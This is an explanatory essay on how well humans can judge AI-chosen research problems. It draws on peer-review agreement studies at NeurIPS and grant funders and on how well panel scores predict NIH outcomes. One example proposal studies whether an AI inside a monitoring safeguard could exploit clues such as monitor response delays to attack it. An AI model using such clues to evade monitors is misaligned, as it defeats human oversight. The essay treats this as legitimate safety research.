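# Can humans judge whether an AI is choosing important research problems?

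## What does it mean to judge a choice of research problem?

Problem choice means deciding what to research, before designing any experiment. Scientists choose problems for themselves, supervisors choose them for students, and funding panels choose them for whole fields when they score proposals. All of them have to estimate the value of work that nobody has done yet. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can now draft research ideas and plan experiments. When they work as agents (programs that act over many steps with little help), they can also carry out many of those experiments. The people who build and use these systems now have to judge whether a proposed problem is worth working on, as funding panels have long done with human applicants.

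### The parts of research taste

Choosing a research problem is one part of what researchers call "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, defines research taste as the ability to pick problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It separates this from implementation, which covers writing code, debugging and running the experiments. Within research taste, problem choice is distinct from experimental taste, which is the ability to decide which experiments to run on a given problem.

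The tasks companies give their staff show the difference. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says a new employee there might have to fix a broken export button. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

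An AI system can be strong in one part of research taste without exercising another. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The effort was unequal, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, so the comparison is little evidence of who is the better researcher. The agents did show good experimental taste, but that is not yet evidence that they can choose problems well, because they had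 a fixed score to measure their progress and nobody choosing a problem has one.

### Importance, tractability and novelty

Judging a research problem involves weighing several distinct considerations, which one proposal from *TASTE* can illustrate. In that study, by Baig, Joren and Benton, AI safety researchers compared proposals written by an AI model. This proposal concerns safeguards meant to work even if an AI system is trying to cause harm, such as having a second model monitor the first. Developers test such a safeguard by giving attackers its design and letting them try to beat it. The proposed research question is whether an AI that has run inside the safeguard would pick up further clues, such as delays in the monitor's responses, and whether those clues would help it attack.

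Importance is how much it would matter if the research succeeded. This research could matter a good deal because, if the clues help attackers, current tests make the safeguards look safer than they are. Tractability is how likely the research is to succeed. The main engineering would take about three weeks by the proposal's estimate, though the experiment provides the clues all at once, while a realistic attacker gathers them gradually. Novelty is how new the work is, and the proposal's case for novelty is that existing tests supply only the design.

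A change in circumstances can affect a project's importance, novelty or tractability without affecting the other two. If another group had published the same measurement last month, the project would no longer be new, but it would be as important and tractable as before. If nobody could build a realistic record of the clues, the question would still be important and new but very hard to answer. If developers had already dropped this kind of safeguard, the project would still be new and feasible but would hardly matter.

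A single overall score hides how a person weighed importance, tractability and novelty. Baig and colleagues recorded discussions between researchers who had scored proposals differently, and traced 21% of the disagreements to how each person weighted or combined these criteria. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. More evidence might settle a disagreement about generalisation, but not one about how much novelty is worth.

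### Judging before the results and after them

People can judge a project in advance, by averaging over its possible outcomes, or afterwards, when they know what happened. The two judgments can be opposite without either being a mistake. For example, a project with a one-in-ten chance of a major advance may be an excellent choice, even though it will look like a failure nine times out of ten.

Whether an experiment worked is a different question from whether it was worth doing. In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) had six AI models propose small experiments that followed up recent papers and set a threshold for each in advance. Three AI models, two of them also proposers, reviewed the evidence. In about half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold, the reviewers still found the evidence informative about the hypothesis. The exact share deserves some caution because the reviewers were language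 models, but the distinction doesn't depend on it, since a clear negative answer can be just what a researcher needed.

Knowledge of the outcome can also affect what looks like a test of foresight. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that most tests of AI research judgement look backwards, either by ranking completed papers or by matching generated ideas to later papers that had high impact. A completed paper contains its results, so a judge who picks the better of two such papers has information that the people who chose the projects did not have. Projects that everyone turned down usually have no outcome to consult.

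### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which different judges, or the same judges on another occasion, reach the same verdict. Validity is the extent to which verdicts match what they are supposed to measure, in this case the later value of the research. Very low reliability rules out high validity, because verdicts that are close to random can't track value. But judges can be highly reliable without being right. If ten reviewers all favour well-known laboratories, they will tend to agree, but whether they are right depends on whether those laboratories choose better problems.

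Validity also belongs to a particular interpretation of a score, and each interpretation needs its own evidence, a principle that *DesignTaste* (2026), a paper on AI-generated visual design, attributes to Messick. For example, *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how closely AI agents anticipate what a research community goes on to cite and pursue. It warns that a close match does not imply better research, since a proposal that nobody took up might have been a valuable direction. The scores can therefore be valid as a measure of prediction and still provide little evidence of merit. To assess merit, the study used experts who did not know where the proposals came from. They judged the AI proposals that matched nothing in the later literature less feasible, and less likely to succeed, than human papers that the agents had failed to match. This evidence is useful, but it relies on expert judgement,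 whose own validity is in doubt.

The kind of error matters as much as the amount. Averaging over many judges removes private noise (errors peculiar to one judge, such as misreading a paragraph) but not shared bias (errors common to all of them). *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) counts steering a body of research among the "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks without clear success criteria on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If that is right, adding reviewers will not be enough to correct errors in judging research direction.

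### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Studies of research judgement often report how frequently judges agree, because nobody knows the right answers. Under some assumptions, researchers can estimate the judges' accuracy from their agreement.

Suppose two judges look at the same pair of proposals, and one of the proposals really is better. Each judge picks it with probability p. This is pairwise accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. If the judges err independently, both are right with probability p², and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². With only two options, judges who are both wrong have also picked the same proposal. So the rate of agreement, A, is

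A = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for accuracy gives

p = ½ (1 + √(2A − 1)).

(The equation has a second solution below one half, for judges who are dependably wrong. Agreement alone cannot exclude it.)

Baig and colleagues compared only the judgements that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion to those of researchers outside the discussion, and found 68% agreement. The formula gives the same rate when p = 0.8 (0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68), so an agreement rate that sounds poor is compatible with judges who are right 80% of the time. This estimate of accuracy is imprecise because it rests on about 65 comparisons. Even if these were fully independent, sampling error alone would allow an accuracy anywhere from roughly 69% to 88%.

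Shared errors change the picture. Let c be the amount by which common mistakes raise the chance that both judges are wrong together. If each judge's own accuracy stays at p, the chance that both are right must rise by c as well, and agreement becomes

A = p² + (1 − p)² + 2c.

Agreement has gone up by 2c, but accuracy has not changed. Two judges who are right only 60% of the time would agree on 52% of pairs if their errors were independent. If their errors have a correlation of one third, they agree on 68%, the same rate as the better judges. For equally accurate judges, the first formula therefore gives the highest accuracy that a given rate of agreement can imply, unless one judge tends to be right where the other is wrong. The last column of the table shows the error correlation that would produce the same agreement between judges who are right only half the time.

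| Agreement in the study by Baig and colleagues | Accuracy if errors are independent | Error correlation at which guessing-level judges agree as often |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (all judgements, before discussion) | 62% | 0.06 |
| 68% (strong confidence, after discussion) | 80% | 0.36 |
| 77% (final benchmark pairs) | 87% | 0.54 |

The 77% that Baig and colleagues call the accuracy of experienced researchers is how often other researchers' scores agreed with one confident researcher's preference between two proposals. It covers only pairs that the confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Nobody has checked the figure against what the proposals would have achieved.

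Two of the formula's assumptions are doubtful here. The first is that both judges are equally accurate. Confident judges may well be more accurate than the people they are compared with. If the two accuracies are p and q, the agreement rate A satisfies 2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so 68% agreement also fits one judge at 90% and another at about 73%. The second assumption is that one proposal is better by a standard both judges accept. If they disagree because they value novelty differently, the formula still counts one of them as mistaken.

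### Oversight, training signals and benchmark labels

How accurate a judge needs to be depends on what people do with the verdict.

In oversight, people check an AI's choices and can approve, redirect or stop them. They need to notice bad proposals but seldom need to rank two good ones, and they can ask questions or order a small pilot study before they commit. But each decision matters individually, and bad proposals may be rare. If five of a hundred proposals are seriously misguided, and a reviewer classifies both good and bad ones correctly 80% of the time, the reviewer will on average catch four of the five and also stop 19 sound projects. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the missed proposal could do.

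A training signal is the set of scores or preferences from which an AI learns what to produce more of. A noisy judge can be more useful for training than a consistent but biased one, because training pools many judgements and independent errors tend to cancel out. A majority vote of 101 independent judges, each only 60% accurate, is right about 98% of the time. Pooling does not remove a bias that the judges share, so the AI learns it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval makes the problem worse, because the mistakes that remain are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

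When a benchmark uses human verdicts as labels, errors in those verdicts limit what it can show about an AI's judgement. If 87% of the labels are correct, a flawless judge scores only 87%, because it is marked wrong on every mislabelled pair. A model that has learned the labellers' biases could score higher. Such labels may be good enough to show that a weak model is weak, but they are poorly suited to recognising a model whose judgement is better than the labellers'.

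### Who chooses the problems in late 2026

The leading AI companies say that people still choose their research problems. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risks from AI agents inside four frontier laboratories. Kanke reports that METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions, which is somewhat weaker than finding that none of them did.

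Company statements from the autumn are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. This measure may understate the agents' influence, because a short sentence recommending that a project be dropped can redirect months of work. In November OpenAI claimed that agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but still called humans "central to AI development", according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

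Anthropic says that humans are better "for now" at choosing which problems matter, but suggests that AI systems may eventually acquire research taste, as they have other abilities they once lacked. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This does not contradict the earlier statement, since Claude could lead work that it did not choose. Outsiders can check little of this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

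People may also decide less than their formal authority suggests. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 practitioners of causal inference an AI agent to help them analyse data and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The participants had the final say, but they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. These were choices of method, and nobody has shown that the same holds for choices of problem. There is some reason to expect it, because in both cases the person has no right answer to check the agent's advice against.

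## Do expert panels agree on which research deserves support?

Researchers can measure how much a verdict depends on the judges by giving the same work to two groups of experts who do not know about each other. This tests reliability but not validity. Still, if the groups often disagree, the outcome depends partly on who judges.

### Two committees for the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have run this test twice. In 2014 the programme chairs randomly divided the reviewers into two committees and had both assess about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that both committees reviewed. Both accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43, or 26%.

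Because both committees reject most papers, they would often agree even if they drew lots. If each accepts a share a of the papers at random, the share on which they disagree is

2a(1 − a).

Two committees that each accepted 25% of submissions at random would disagree on 37.5% of them. The real committees disagreed about two thirds as often.

By 2021 the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers suspected that reviewing had become more arbitrary. For *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) duplicated 10% of the submissions. Each copy went to a separate committee, made up of reviewers and an area chair, who manages the reviews and recommends a decision. The committees did not know about the duplication. They disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, and the results were close to those of 2014.

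| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two verdicts | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same if decisions were random | about 75% | 77% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 15% |
| The same if decisions were random | about 25% | 23% |

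So other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure is imprecise. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and 64% of accepted papers would have survived a second review. The 2021 disagreement rate is somewhat low because it includes 118 papers that were withdrawn after the reviews, on which the committees could not disagree. Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that the rate rises to 26.6% without them. Random decisions on the remaining papers would have produced a rate of about 39%.

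Reviewers in other fields also disagree. Bornmann (2014), in *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review*, cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal reviewing that found average agreement of 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 2021 NeurIPS committees reached 0.35, but they had the advantage of each combining several reviewers' judgments.

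In both experiments, reviewers scored finished papers for rigour and clarity as well as importance. In 2014, reviewers also said whether each paper could have a major impact or was unlikely to have much. This question was the closest either experiment came to measuring agreement about importance. The two committees' average quality scores had a correlation of 0.55, but their impact ratings had a correlation of only 0.27. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since a choice between two options carries less information than a score out of ten.

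In October 2026, Huang described the 2014 and 2021 experiments as the only direct measurements of how much a new set of reviewers would change a conference's decisions. To estimate this for ICLR, another machine learning conference, Huang fitted a statistical model to 134,912 public reviews from 2017 to 2025 and simulated two committees for each paper. In the simulations, a new committee changed 20–25% of decisions, with no clear trend over the nine years. The true rate may be higher, because when Huang tested the method on the 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% disagreement and the actual figure was 26.6%.

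### Judging the same grant proposals

Grant reviewers assess work that nobody has done yet, so their task is closer to choosing research problems. Researchers have studied how well these reviewers agree for decades. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1981 study by Cole, Cole and Simon among earlier comparisons of independent reviewers, and describes reliability in this literature as typically poor.

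Studies of grant review usually express reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals, rather than from differences between reviewers or from chance. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) cite values of 0.17 to 0.37 for single reviews in an early study of the US National Science Foundation. Their own analysis starts from 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and finds values of 0.18 to 0.29, so reviewers in the newer data are no more reliable than those in the early study.

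How much reviewer disagreement affects an applicant depends on how close the proposal is to the funding line. According to Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Mayo and colleagues (2006) found that even the top-ranked proposal in a competition would have missed the cut-off 9% to 35% of the time, depending on which pair of reviewers it got.

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, estimated the role of chance in funding decisions using the scores of 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. Each proposal had gone to one of 45 panels with 7 to 13 members (LabOnline, *Winning research funding roulette can come down to chance*). Using a method called bootstrapping, the researchers drew a new set of scores at random from those the panel members gave, recalculated the average, checked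 whether the proposal would still win funding, and repeated this many times. Of the 620 proposals that had won funding, 59% missed out in some draws. Of all 2,705 proposals, 9% won in every draw and 61% never won.

The 59% includes proposals that lost in only a few draws, so it is not the probability that a funded project would lose under other reviewers. But the method may understate the role of chance, because it reuses the original panel's opinions and cannot show what a different group would have thought.

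The most pessimistic result comes from a study of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the agency's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer scored consistently, but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

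The 2017 paper by the same team describes what is apparently the same set of 25 applications, all of which eventually won NIH funding, nine only after revision. The reviewers who showed "no agreement" were therefore comparing good proposals with other good proposals. When proposals differ little in quality, most of the variation in scores has to come from the reviewers. The result shows that experts could not rank strong applications consistently, but not that they would fail to tell a strong application from a hopeless one.

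Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) report an apparent counterexample in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*. They found high agreement among reviewers in a large European Union programme, and suggest that this may partly reflect the high quality of the proposals, which generally scored well. But if reviewers give nearly every proposal a high score, their scores will be close together even when they cannot tell the proposals apart. Hesselberg and colleagues saw this at one Norwegian funder, which had the closest scores for the same application but the lowest reliability of the four.

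### What discussion changes

Funding panels usually meet to discuss proposals. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) tested whether discussion makes panels' verdicts more reliable than their reviewers' separate scores. At the Academy of Finland, they randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which both assessed the same 65 applications. According to Wang's summary, the two panels' verdicts after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores.

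In a 2017 study, Pier and colleagues filmed four recreated NIH panels with a total of 42 experienced reviewers. Three reviewers on a panel scored each application in advance and presented it to the others. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications, and everyone gave a final score. The table shows agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

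| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced agreement between panels. Before discussion, three panels gave one application, called "Abel" in the paper, average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). Afterwards, the assigned reviewers' averages were 2.0, 2.7 and 5.0. The fourth panel didn't discuss the application because it had ranked it too low.

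The evidence that agreement fell between panels is weaker than the evidence that it rose within them, because only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel. The rise within panels partly reflects the rules, which discourage other members from scoring outside the range that the three assigned reviewers announce. Even so, the study provides no evidence that as a panel's members came to agree, they moved closer to what other experts would conclude.

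The recordings suggest that panels disagree with each other partly because each develops its own standards through discussion. Reviewers often explained their own scores or challenged someone else's, as in the remark that gave the paper its title. These exchanges helped each panel work out what counted as an "excellent" application, but different panels could reach different answers. A persuasive member can also make one panel's scores differ from another's by swaying the whole panel.

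This reduces the value of having many people in the room. If the errors of any two panel members have a correlation of r, the average of n members is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reviewers. With r = 0.5, a panel of twelve is worth fewer than two independent reviewers. Anyone who looked only at how closely the twelve agreed would think they were far more reliable than that. Baig and colleagues avoided this problem by using outsiders for comparison.

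The 2014 NeurIPS data show a similar pattern. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model in which about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after correction for harshness, reflects a view of the paper that all its reviewers share. If that were right, the average score from three reviewers on one committee should have had a correlation of about 0.75 with the average from three reviewers on the other, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, so part of their agreement came from the committee rather than the paper.

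Discussion does not always reduce agreement between panels. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before the authors' replies and the discussion, and 0.586 afterwards. Discussion can still change outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues (2015) found that it moved about one application in ten across a hypothetical funding line, more often from above it to below. It can help when one reviewer has spotted something the others missed, such as a faulty proof. But a second panel in which nobody spots the fault will still reach a different verdict.

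### Near the cut-off and far from it

Even a noisy process gives consistent decisions about proposals far from the funding line. Suppose a panel's average score contains a normally distributed random error. If a proposal's true quality is exactly on the line, two panels will disagree about it half the time. If its quality is one standard deviation of that error from the line, they will disagree 27% of the time. At two standard deviations, this falls to about 4%.

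Many of the split decisions at NeurIPS in 2021 were close. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers with split decisions. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did the chair think the other committee had been right. Overall disagreement drops from 23% to 16% if one ignores the splits within the margin that chairs had marked as acceptable either way. The remaining disagreements are harder to attribute to chance in borderline cases. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

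Based on data from the Swiss National Science Foundation, Heyard and colleagues (2022) proposed that funders draw lots among proposals near the funding boundary, where rankings are very uncertain. In one release of the foundation's reviewer votes, Wang found that 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one vote above that boundary.

The evidence that reviewers recognise bad work more reliably than good work, as researchers often claim, is weaker than it looks. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of that difference comes from the scoring scale. Scores from 1.0 to 1.9 counted as fundable and scores from 2.0 to 5.0 did not, so two reviewers could score a poor application very differently and still both reject it.

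Base rates are similarly misleading at NeurIPS, where most papers are rejected. In 2021, a second committee confirmed 85% of rejections but only 49% of acceptances. Chance alone would have confirmed 77% of rejections and 23% of acceptances. In both cases, the committees disagreed about 35% less often than chance would predict, so the gap between 85% and 49% does not show that they were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones.

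The committees agreed less, relative to chance, as the cut-off became stricter. When Beygelzimer and colleagues also counted the rejected papers that chairs had marked as possible acceptances, the committees did 35% better than chance. This fell to 25% when the researchers counted only the firmer acceptances, 16% of the papers, and to 8% for the roughly 3% that each committee chose for talks or other special attention. For this last group, one committee picked 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common.

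So a proposal far above the ordinary line is fairly safe, but choosing the best few means drawing a new line among strong proposals, and the committees barely agreed on that choice. The sample of papers is small, and Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the chairs also considered factors such as interest to a broad audience when choosing these papers. That makes the comparison a less clean test of scoring but more relevant to importance, which calls for the same kind of judgement.

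### How many reviewers an average needs

Averaging independent reviews makes the result more reliable. If a single review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. R is also the correlation one would expect between the averages of two separate groups of k reviewers.

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals. Each proposal received about 26 reviews, which was enough to estimate r for several criteria. For "overall impact", the score that counts most in funding decisions, three reviewers achieved a reliability of only 0.2. It would take 12 to reach 0.5, which Forscher and colleagues consider a reasonable minimum. For "significance", the NIH criterion closest to importance, reaching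 0.5 would take 17 reviewers.

The table compares these results with the Norwegian data and with Huang's estimate for NeurIPS, which assumes four reviewers per committee. Many researchers regard 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability.

| What reviewers judged | Reliability of one review | Reviewers for 0.5 | Reviewers for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance of NIH proposals | about 0.06 | 17 | about 51 |
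| Overall impact of NIH proposals | about 0.08 | 12 | about 36 |
| Applications to the least reliable Norwegian funder | 0.18 | 5 | 14 |
| Papers at NeurIPS 2021 | 0.26 | 3 | 9 |
| Applications to the most reliable Norwegian funder | 0.29 | 3 | 8 |

Neither threshold makes decisions stable. The committees' scores at NeurIPS in 2021 had a correlation of nearly 0.6, but a different committee would still have rejected half of the accepted papers. If scores follow a normal distribution and each committee accepts the top 23%, then even with a correlation of 0.75, each committee would reject nearly 40% of the papers the other accepted.

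Wang cites a more encouraging result from Sorrell and colleagues (2018), who found little benefit from having more than four reviewers. But they measured how well the reviewers' average score predicted the funding board's decision, not whether another group of reviewers would give the same score.

Reviewers agreed much less in the NIH data than in the Norwegian data, probably in part because all 48 NIH proposals eventually won funding, whereas the Norwegian data include weak applications. Something similar could happen with AI-written proposals. If a model learns to avoid obvious flaws, its proposals may become more alike in quality, and the same reviewers would then agree less about which is best, even though their skill had not changed. This is an inference from grant review, and it would be wrong if the model's proposals still differed greatly in ways that experts could recognise.

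Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers were most consistent when they rated the investigator. They suspect this is because anyone can count publications and past grants. Such shortcuts offer little help in judging a proposal from an AI system with no comparable record.

Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers would not reduce disagreement much either. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that removing these differences entirely would reduce average disagreement by about 1.5%. Most disagreement in the Norwegian data came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications. Differences in harshness can still matter near the funding line, however. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports that Johnson (2008) analyzed 18,959 NIH applications and found that reviewer bias influenced up to a quarter of funding decisions.

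Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what they had predicted. This could be because specialists notice problems on which informed people differ, or because funders send them the hardest applications. Reviewers with more responsibility for examining an application in depth disagreed about 6% less.

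## Do panel scores predict which projects turn out to matter?

Reviewers who often disagree can still be right on average. To test whether their scores are valid, researchers compare them with what the projects have produced some years later. The largest such comparisons use NIH grants, and two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same data.

### Two analyses of the same grants

Li and Agha (2015) analysed 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. The R01 is the agency's standard grant for a single research project. Each application had a percentile score that ranked it among those its committee reviewed, with lower scores being better. Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged each grant, the citations those papers received, and the patents that drew on the work. They compared grants from the same committee and year, and adjusted for the applicant's publications,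 earlier grants, career stage and institution.

A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations. The review *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* also gives their figures of 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. Without adjustments, a committee could look perceptive just by favouring successful applicants. Adjusting for publication history reduced the difference in citations from 19.6% to 15.2%, and the remaining adjustments hardly changed it, so the reviewers apparently noticed something about the proposals that the applicants' records did not show.

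Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better, because the NIH's funding cutoff is seldom looser than that and has been close to 10 at some institutes. Within this group, the score accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. The more-cited half of the grants had an average score of 9.2, and the less-cited half averaged 9.9. Of the 1,987 grants with a score of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

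Fang and colleagues also calculated an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.54. The AUC is the chance that a random grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half, with ties counted as half. This is the pairwise accuracy for such pairs, and guessing would give 0.5.

These numbers are compatible with Li and Agha's. Li and Agha estimated how average output changes with the score, while Fang and colleagues asked how well the score sorts individual grants. In Li and Agha's full data, the average grant received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Before any adjustment, a score one standard deviation worse went with 18.6% fewer citations, or about 54. That is less than a tenth of the standard deviation between grants and implies that scores explain roughly 0.9% of the variation, which is almost the same result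 as the reanalysis.

Which figure matters depends on the decision. A funder that supports thousands of projects can gain a good deal from a 15% difference in the average, but a score that picks the better of two strong proposals 54% of the time helps very little in choosing between them.

Both teams found the clearest signal among the best scores. Li and Agha estimated that grants near the top of the ranking produced about 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants near the 10th percentile, enough to double the average number. In the reanalysis, grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than those with worse scores, but from 3 upwards the difference was not significant. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* concludes that there is essentially no signal between 2% and 20%, the range in which funding lines usually fall. That conclusion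 is too strong, because if citations decline gradually as scores get worse, neighbouring scores can be statistically indistinguishable even though a score of 5 predicts more citations than a score of 18.

The review also suggests that the signal at the top could come from the Matthew effect, the tendency of established scientists to receive credit because they are established. Li and Agha's adjustments for past papers and grants make this less likely to be the full explanation, but those counts don't fully capture a scientist's reputation.

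Even the 1% may be too high, because Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of each award. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while funding lines became stricter, so newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. This would create a correlation even if reviewers could not predict citations at all. These trends cannot explain Li and Agha's result, since they compared grants from the same year.

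### Smaller studies of funded grants

Researchers at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the NIH, ran similar tests on heart and circulation research. In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, Lauer and colleagues (2015) followed 6,873 grants and counted the papers among the 10% most cited for their topic, type and year. Grants with better rankings produced somewhat more of these papers, but the ranking was barely better than guessing at identifying which grants would produce one (AUC 0.52). Better-ranked grants also had larger budgets, and the association disappeared when the researchers counted top papers per million dollars.

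*Percentile Ranking and Citation Impact* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study of 1,492 of the institute's grants, found no association between ranking and citations. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that the best-ranked grants had more successful top papers, as in the larger data. These studies don't independently confirm each other, because they cover the same kind of grant at the same institute in overlapping years. Many of the grants are probably in Li and Agha's data as well.

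The result most favourable to panel scores comes from outside the NIH. In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) studied a biomedical programme that funded 227 of 2,063 applications, with reviews run by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Scores explained 44% of the variation in citations, compared with about 1% at the NIH.

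Most of that contrast comes from the method. Gallo and colleagues first averaged the citations of all grants with the same score, then compared the 21 averages. Averaging removes most of the differences between grants with equal scores, which the score cannot predict. They also compared the better-scoring grants with the rest, without averaging. The reported test result (t = 2.66) implies that this division explains about 3% of the variation between individual grants.

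That is still better than the NIH figure, and it does not seem to depend on differences between fields. Barnett and colleagues adjusted the citations of the same 227 projects for field and year in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (2018), and again found that projects with better average scores had clearly more citations. Gallo and colleagues suggest that this programme's results differed from the NIH's because it assembled new panels to suit each year's applications, did not accept resubmissions, and funded some projects with scores that the NIH would probably have considered too low.

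### Range restriction

All these studies are limited because reviewers score every application, but researchers usually see results only for the funded ones. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015), Lindner and Nakamura looked at 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008. The NIH funded 17.4% of them, and 97% of the funded applications had percentile scores of 30 or better. A study of funded grants therefore mostly compares good scores with slightly better ones. This makes the correlation between scores and results look weaker than it would among all applicants, an effect called range restriction.

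Suppose that scores have a correlation of 0.40 with the later value of the research among all applicants, that both follow a normal distribution, and that the funder supports the top-scoring fifth. Within that fifth, the standard deviation of the scores is only 0.47 times as large as before. Luck, the skill of the team and everything else that affects the result still vary as much as they did. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the ratio of the two standard deviations, the correlation among funded projects is

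r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

which gives

r′ = (0.40 × 0.47) / √(0.84 + 0.16 × 0.22) ≈ 0.20.

The reviewers are as good as before, but the correlation has halved. They would pick an above-median project over a below-median one 68% of the time among all applicants, and about 59% of the time among the fifth that were funded.

Lindner and Nakamura give a real example in which the full range was available. Scores on Thorndike's screening test for pilots correlated at 0.64 with completing training. Among the top-scoring 13% of applicants, the correlation was only 0.18. The formula predicts a smaller drop, to about 0.34. The difference may be partly because completing training is a yes-or-no outcome.

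Even after correcting for range restriction, NIH panel scores probably do not predict outcomes well. In Fang and colleagues' regression, scores explained 0.8% of the variation among grants in the top fifth, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. Under the assumptions of the worked example, the correlation among all applicants would be about 0.19, equivalent to a pairwise accuracy of 58%. This estimate is rough because nobody knows whether the same relation holds among unfunded applications.

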